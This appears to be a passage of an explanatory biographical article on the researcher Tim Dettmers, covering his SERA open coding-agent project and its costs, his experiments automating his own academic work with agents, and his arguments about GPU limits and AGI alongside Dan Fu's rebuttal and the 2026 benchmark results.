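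The published costs vary. Shen and colleagues put the cost of beating earlier open models at $2,000, or 40 days on one GPU, including data and training. They estimate that matching Devstral-Small-2 costs $9,000. The Decoder's *Allen AI's SERA brings open coding agents to private repos* gives Ai2's figures for the same two goals as $400 and $12,000. Dettmers's essay gives $500 for the first. Part of the difference may come from how people run the teacher, since the researchers found that paying for it through an online service cost about half as much as running it on their own GPUs, but that would reduce $2,000 only to about $1,000. Many university groups could afford even the highest of these estimates. The reported scores also differ slightly. On the day of the release, SiliconANGLE's *Ai2 launches family of open-source AI developer agents* (2026) gave more than 55 per cent, compared with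 54.2 in the paper.

Dettmers is most enthusiastic about training a model on a company's private code. To simulate this, the team trained a separate model for each of three projects in SWE-bench, using 8,000 examples and spending about $1,300 per model, this time with GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher. On Django, a tool for building websites, the student solved 52.2 per cent of the tasks and the teacher 51.2. The student scored 51.1 to the teacher's 48.9 on the mathematics library Sympy, but 37.1 to the teacher's 43.5 on Sphinx, which produces documentation. Both of the student's leads are within the variation between runs, so it roughly matched its teacher on two of the three projects. The evidence for using a project's own code is stronger, because 8,000 Django examples were enough to reach the teacher's level on Django, while 16,000 examples from other projects were not.

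In his essay, Dettmers argues that a student can overtake its teacher because the teacher has never seen the private code. The experiment does not test this, since all three projects are public and popular and the teacher had very likely trained on them. Private code might favour the student more, or the teacher might produce worse examples from code it does not know. The training data also overlaps slightly with the test, because in step 3 the researchers showed the teacher a real example from SWE-bench Verified as a guide to format, although they say that no information about the test's bugs entered the training data. On Dev Interrupted, Dettmers advised companies to build tests from their own code, because the big models have almost certainly trained on the public ones.

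Shen deserves much of the credit for SERA. Ai2 (2026) says that a single researcher did most of the work, and the paper describes a team of one researcher, two engineers and two advisers. Shen, Shah and Dettmers wrote the paper with Ali Farhadi and with Daniel Tormoen, who built the software that lets people use SERA inside Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Dettmers is listed last, as senior advisers usually are, whereas he was first author on most of his quantization papers.

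### Automating a professor's work

Two weeks before the release of SERA, Dettmers published *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?*, an account of eight months spent trying to automate his own job, mostly with Claude Code. He used a method from his years in factories, timing each step of a process and asking whether a machine would save more time than it takes to set up. On Dev Interrupted he gave the example of a daily task that takes ten minutes. If ten hours of programming cut it to nine minutes, it takes 600 days to recover the time spent. He adds that this calculation can mislead, because someone who fails at one automation may learn enough to do the next one quickly.

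He used agents mainly for writing. He says AI produced more than 95 per cent of the text of this essay and of "Why AGI Will Not Happen". He talks into a microphone for about an hour, agents spend ten minutes turning the transcript into a draft in his style, and he edits it for about two hours. Such a post used to take him days. Grant proposals need a stricter structure, so he has an agent work out a sentence-by-sentence template from proposals he likes. The agent then questions him until it has material for every part. Four pages take about an hour and a half. When he oversees peer review for a conference, an agent collects the reviews and the authors' replies, points out disagreements, and helps him draft a recommendation. He accepts that this use may be controversial.

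Email was his clearest failure. Over two months he spent more than 100 hours on a system to sort messages, summarise them and draft replies. But he still had to read the summaries and correct the drafts, and he could sort a message himself in about five seconds. He tried again with an interface like that of Vim, the text editor he uses, and got faster for a while before the gains levelled off. He eventually timed the system against ordinary Gmail and found that Gmail was faster.

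These are all Dettmers's own reports about himself, and he describes a timed comparison only for email. The email result is easier to believe because he badly wanted the system to work. For the other tasks he relies on his memory of how long the work used to take, and he does not say whether the proposals were funded or whether anyone judged the reviews to be better. He also thinks agents are a significant reason his first year as a professor felt easy, along with some luck.

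In the essay he wrote that most tasks outside software engineering gain nothing from running several agents in parallel, but a few weeks later, on Dev Interrupted, he said he was now doing this with all kinds of work. He gave each agent enough to do while he instructed the next. He said that the amount of text his agents generated was doubling about every ten days, and he treated it as a rough measure of productivity, though an agent can generate a lot of text without achieving much. That growth is unlikely to have lasted, since it would mean a thousandfold increase in 100 days. He had less success in passing his tools on to his students, because they work differently from him.

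### Honours

On his website, Dettmers lists the Jeff Dean–Heidi Hopper Endowed Regental Fellowship for 2018/2019, during his doctorate, and a best-reviewer award from NeurIPS in 2021. For 2023 he lists the Martin & Beate Block Award, the Madrona Prize, a PyTorch Foundation Award and a Google Open Source Award. He gives no reasons for any of them, but his biography for the PyTorch conference connects the last two with bitsandbytes.

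His 2024 AI2050 fellowship from Schmidt Sciences supports a project to help scientists in fields such as medicine adapt AI models without expert knowledge or expensive machines. Dettmers proposes to have AI models do the adapting and to make the process efficient enough for consumer hardware, which would combine his work on agents with his work on quantization. He may also have received Google's ML and Systems Junior Faculty Award in 2025, but the only source for this is the unofficial *Faculty Profile*, which dates the AI2050 fellowship a year too late.

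## Public views on AI progress and AGI

Dettmers has doubted since at least 2023 that AI will reach AGI (artificial general intelligence), by which he means AI that can do everything humans can, including physical work. His reasons are mostly about hardware and have changed little, but his opinion of what the models can do rose a great deal between 2024 and 2026.

### The 2023 forecasts

In their Manifold interview, Steve Hsu asked Dettmers what he expected in the next three to five years. Dettmers said that individual GPUs would hardly improve, so companies would have to use more of them, perhaps a million at Google or OpenAI. He said the network would then become the bottleneck, because signals between GPUs cannot travel faster than light. He expected AI to reach physical limits in about ten years, around 2033.

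Hsu remarked that he had not mentioned AGI. Dettmers replied that a single human brain still had more computing power than all the world's supercomputers, though he gave no figures, and that hardware would not close the gap. He acknowledged that neural networks might need less computing power than a brain because they learn more efficiently. But he compared AI to self-driving cars, which handle most situations and fail at the last few. He said GPT-4 seemed impressive on subjects the user knew little about but did poorly on narrow expert questions. He expected powerful tools that would outperform people at many tasks but never match them at others.

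Dettmers predicted that people would use one quantized base model with many adapters, each fine-tuned for a narrow job, and software to send each request to the right adapter. That would have favored QLoRA, the method he invented, but the leading models of 2026 are general-purpose. He may have been partly right about cheap specialised models. According to StationLM, a site with machine-written podcast summaries, companies in mid-2026 were paying extra for the best closed models on important tasks and using small open ones for high-volume background work.

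### Open models, reasoning and code in 2024

In November 2024, Dettmers told Nathan Lambert, a colleague at Ai2 who hosts Interconnects, that "we are at the end of open source models now". He had heard that Meta would not release its next model, Llama 4, and he did not expect open models to reach the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. Later in the conversation he said that open source would still win over time. He thought people did not need much better models, but did need to fine-tune the existing ones and build them into their own systems, which is harder with a company's online service that may change without notice.

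The first forecast failed quickly. Meta released Llama 4's parameters in April 2025, and Chinese companies went further. In December 2025 Dettmers wrote that two of them, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, had reached frontier performance with modest resources. He preferred Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for coding. By late 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by some months, so they were well past GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. According to StationLM, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 is closing the gap in finding security bugs. Because a gap remains, open source has not won yet either.

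Dettmers was also wrong about reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Just after OpenAI introduced o1, the first well-known reasoning model, he called reasoning "a really bad research direction". Drawing on neuroscience, he equated reasoning with working memory, the small temporary store in which people hold and manipulate information, and said it correlates only weakly with intelligence. He gave himself as an example: he is dyslexic and puts his working memory for symbols in the bottom 5 per cent. Psychologists generally find a fairly strong correlation, and in any case a language model might benefit from writing out its steps even if people do not. Thirteen months later his preferred coding model was a reasoning model. He also counts better reasoning among the improvements in Qwen 3, the model behind SERA.

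Dettmers told Lambert that he found AI "pretty useless for code", three months after he had moved his research to coding agents. He made exceptions for routine code and for programming languages he did not know well. He said the models made bad design choices for the core of a system, which took more of his time later. He dropped this view as the models improved. By January 2026 he thought agents should write more than 90 per cent of all code and text.

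In the interview, he also expected AI companies to grow for perhaps a couple more years and then follow the pattern of the dot-com boom, with 95 per cent failing and the rest having a major impact. This forecast is too loosely dated to check.

### "Why AGI Will Not Happen"

Dettmers published his fullest argument on 10 December 2025. He had suggested on Twitter that Google's latest Gemini model might mark a plateau in AI progress, and many people replied that he was too pessimistic. AI turned his dictation into nearly all of the text, but the ideas are recognisably his. His points about stalled hardware and physical limits, and even his remarks about cooking and brain size, also appear in the 2023 interview.

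He starts from the principle that "computation is physical". A processor has to gather pieces of information and then combine them. Smaller transistors have made the combining very efficient, but he says the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance. As evidence, he cites the three levels of cache, the fast memory built into a chip. All three use the same technology, yet the larger ones are slower because they are further from the circuits that do the arithmetic. Memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. Manufacturers could easily build a chip capable of 10 exaflops (10 billion billion calculations a second), he writes, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

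Dettmers applies the same reasoning to the transformer, the design behind most language models. Its attention layers gather information from distant parts of a text, and its other layers process it. He thinks this is close to the best physically possible arrangement, though he offers no measurement of how close, and that new designs will therefore bring only small gains.

His second principle is that linear progress needs exponential resources. This is partly because machines and materials take up space and get in each other's way, and partly because most new ideas in a mature field refine old ones, so each adds less than the one before. His example is particle physics, where experiments costing billions have mostly ruled theories out.

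The cost of improving AI models depends on the price of computation. Suppose each equal step in quality takes ten times as much computation as the last. If GPUs deliver ten times more computation per dollar by the time of each step, every step costs the same, say $100 million. If GPUs stop improving, the next three steps cost $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. Dettmers accepts that larger models trained on more data will keep getting better, but he argues that falling prices no longer offset the exponential growth in computation, as they once did, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

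### Did GPUs peak in 2018?

This argument relies on his claim that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, he writes, manufacturers have added features that can be added only once: 16-bit arithmetic, special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers (Tensor Cores), faster memory, hardware for moving blocks of data, and then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. He cites his own work with Zettlemoyer to argue that 4 bits is the limit, and that any further change would trade memory against speed. He expects improvements to whole racks of GPUs to run out in 2026 or 2027.

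The dates do not quite fit, because NVIDIA's data-centre chips had fast 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017. He also gives no prices. The research group Epoch AI reported in *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (2023) that computation per dollar on machine-learning GPUs had doubled about every two years. Switching from 32-bit to specialised 16-bit arithmetic gave roughly another tenfold gain in speed. The price trend averages chips from before and after 2018, so it is only indirect evidence against a peak in that year. But Epoch AI also found that memory capacity and bandwidth doubled only every four years, which supports Dettmers's point that moving data is the harder problem.

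Dettmers's claim about 2018 depends largely on whether one-off features count. Each halving of the number of bits roughly doubles the arithmetic a chip can do, so going from 16 bits to 4 gives about a fourfold gain, which users get even if no one can repeat it. The claim is therefore probably wrong if taken literally. His argument that few such steps remain is stronger, though engineers might still find a kind of improvement he has not thought of.

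AI could keep improving even if hardware has stalled. Dettmers himself says that Moonshot and Z.ai caught up with the leaders without large resources, and that better software could make expensive data centres a liability. If so, research can produce progress without cheaper GPUs. He would answer that ideas have diminishing returns too, but he has much less evidence for that in AI than for the limits of memory.

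### AGI, superintelligence and the movements he blames

Dettmers complains that people in the San Francisco Bay Area always put AGI a few years away, but define it to exclude physical work. He includes physical work because he considers it the largest part of the economy. He argues that robot learning follows scaling laws much like those of language models, but that data from the physical world costs far too much to collect. In his view, factories already have specialised machines that a general-purpose robot could not beat, and many of the remaining jobs, such as sewing sleeves onto T-shirts, are not worth automating. At home, he would rather spend two minutes unloading his own dishwasher than have a robot do it.

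The cost of data is a reason to think general robots will be hard to build. The T-shirt and dishwasher examples only suggest that few people would buy one, which is compatible with AGI being possible.

Dettmers argues against a common account of how superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would arise. In that account, an AI as capable as a human improves itself, then uses its new abilities to improve further. He argues that self-improvement, like any other improvement, takes exponentially growing resources. In his view, a very capable AI could fill gaps in what technology can do, but it could not extend those capabilities without limit. For example, it would not do much to speed up the development, manufacture and testing of new memory chips.

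These diminishing returns do not rule out superintelligence, because they do not show where progress stops. Dettmers's biological example has the same weakness. He argues that human brains cannot grow larger because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to supply her own brain and the baby's. However, a brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large data centre uses hundreds of millions. His example shows that intelligence has physical limits, but gives no reason to think the limit for machines is close to the one for people.

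Dettmers traces the idea of superintelligence to philosophers in Oxford and says it spread to the Bay Area through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and the rationalists, a largely online community devoted to clear reasoning. He accuses both groups of amplifying bad ideas in an echo chamber and of treating intelligence as something abstract. But he names no philosopher and responds to no particular text, so readers cannot judge whether the people he criticises ignore physical limits. He was milder in 2023, when he told Hsu that some people in AI safety found it frightening that strangers might train powerful models together over the internet, and called the technology a "double edged sword".

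### The case for spreading AI through the economy

Dettmers wants companies and governments to concentrate on diffusion, the use of AI throughout the economy, rather than on superintelligence. He thinks US companies are betting that the best model will take the whole market, while in China the government subsidises applications and people settle for models that are good enough. He considers the Chinese approach more sensible, especially if models stop improving. He also thinks more software alone would not help much, because a lot of existing software already does its job.

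He also thinks diffusion puts the leading American laboratories at risk. Running a very large model cheaply currently takes many GPUs and enough users to keep them busy. With better open software, he argues, small organisations could run a model of about 300 billion parameters as efficiently as OpenAI runs its own, and the big companies' advantage "might vanish overnight". Cheaper chips, such as Huawei's, or a research advance elsewhere could also end that advantage.

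His evidence on China is thin and consists mainly of a remark that an 80-year-old grandmother there may well use AI every day. His argument holds up reasonably well without it, because a model that nobody uses has no economic effect, however capable it is. The argument also does not depend on AGI being impossible.

### Dan Fu's reply

A week later Dan Fu published a rebuttal, "Yes, AGI Can Happen". Fu is an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego. He also leads work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs, at Together AI, which sells computing for AI. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Fu accepts that the physical constraints are real but argues that AI is nowhere near them. The best training runs use only about 20 per cent of the arithmetic their GPUs could theoretically do, and running the finished model often uses less than 10 per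 cent. He thinks better software, designed together with the hardware, could recover much of the rest, and that training with 4-bit numbers would also help.

Full use of the chips would make training at most five times faster, which is useful but less than a single tenfold step in the example above. Dettmers can also cite the low figures as evidence, because he describes the same problem of arithmetic units waiting for data. He and Fu disagree about how much of the waiting is avoidable. Fu's experience of writing kernels gives him good reason to think that much of it is, although his employer also benefits if customers believe so. The title of *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, an interview with a chip analyst on the website of the investor Sequoia Capital, gives a larger figure, describing joint design of hardware and software as "AI's Real 100x".

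Fu's other main point is that companies trained the models of 2025 on older hardware, so their performance did not reflect what clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs would make possible. This is a good answer to anyone who saw a plateau in 2025, but it does not affect Dettmers's longer-term argument, since he too expected another year or two of gains.

Dettmers and Fu appeared together on 22 January 2026 in *The End of GPU Scaling?*, an episode of The MAD Podcast hosted by the investor Matt Turck. According to the programme's outline, they disagreed about hardware but agreed that AI's impact comes from usefulness and diffusion. Fu said that agents could already help with GPU kernels, which he regards as one of the hardest programming tasks, and compared managing agents to managing interns. Dettmers argued that people must use agents or be left behind. He therefore shares Fu's view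 that existing models are very useful, though he rejects Fu's optimism about AGI.

### The evidence from 2026

The suggestion of a plateau has not held up. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can explore unfamiliar environments, work out the goal of each and reach it, without written instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reported that when the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1 per cent. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reported that by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3 per cent in November, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

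These scores count heavily against Dettmers's 2024 view of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent when the testers used software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, 37 points more than it scored without this record. The record works rather like the working memory that Dettmers considered unimportant. The scores do not settle the dispute with Fu, because they do not show whether the gains came from more hardware, better training or both. They also do not refute the forecast that scaling would last one or two more years, since that period ends between December 2026 and December 2027.

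NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that AGI "has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither defined the term, as the AGI Society points out. Under Dettmers's definition they are wrong, because a high score on an on-screen test does not show that a system can do physical work. But his definition also makes his forecast harder to disprove. If AI took over every desk job and robots still could not sew a T-shirt, he could say that AGI had not happened, though most people would think the world had changed about as much as believers in AGI predicted.

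Dettmers made a more specific forecast about coding agents in his January 2026 essay on SERA, where he wrote that he would not be surprised if academic labs reproduced frontier-level performance on private code by the end of the year. With less than a month left, this looks unlikely. SERA itself did not achieve it, and he acknowledged that a 32-billion-parameter model would not yet give frontier performance. Closed models have also improved a great deal since January, making the target harder to reach. An academic lab may have managed it on some company's code, but outsiders could hardly check the result without seeing that code.

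### His views since the essay

Since then, Dettmers has written more about work and research than about AGI itself. In January 2026 he argued that software engineers would keep their jobs even if agents could do everything, because there would never be enough GPUs for agents to do everything at once, and people would still have to decide what was worth doing. He added that many of his friends at the leading laboratories had expected software engineering to be fully automated very soon, but had mostly changed their minds over nine months of trying to automate their own work.

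In September, Dettmers (2026) described in *dlab Open Source Week* how he asked a class of 150 students whether they feared not finding a job, and about 80 per cent raised their hands. Doctoral students were telling him that academic research had become meaningless and that they wanted to leave for a frontier laboratory. He thinks both groups wrongly assume that the future belongs to whoever has the most GPUs. He expects university labs to do the most exciting work of the next decade because their limited resources force them to think, as he says happened to him after he left Meta.

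He gives agents much of the credit for this opportunity. He writes that a project that used to take a year of engineering and experiments now takes weeks, and sometimes days. That is hard to reconcile with his essay of nine months earlier, in which he expected AI to bring only incremental improvements to AI research. His answer is that "The difficulty did not disappear. It moved." When any single project is easy, a single paper is no longer worth much, and a lab has to produce a whole set of tools that work together. This repeats his argument about diminishing returns, but doing a year's work in weeks is a much larger gain than readers of the essay would have expected.
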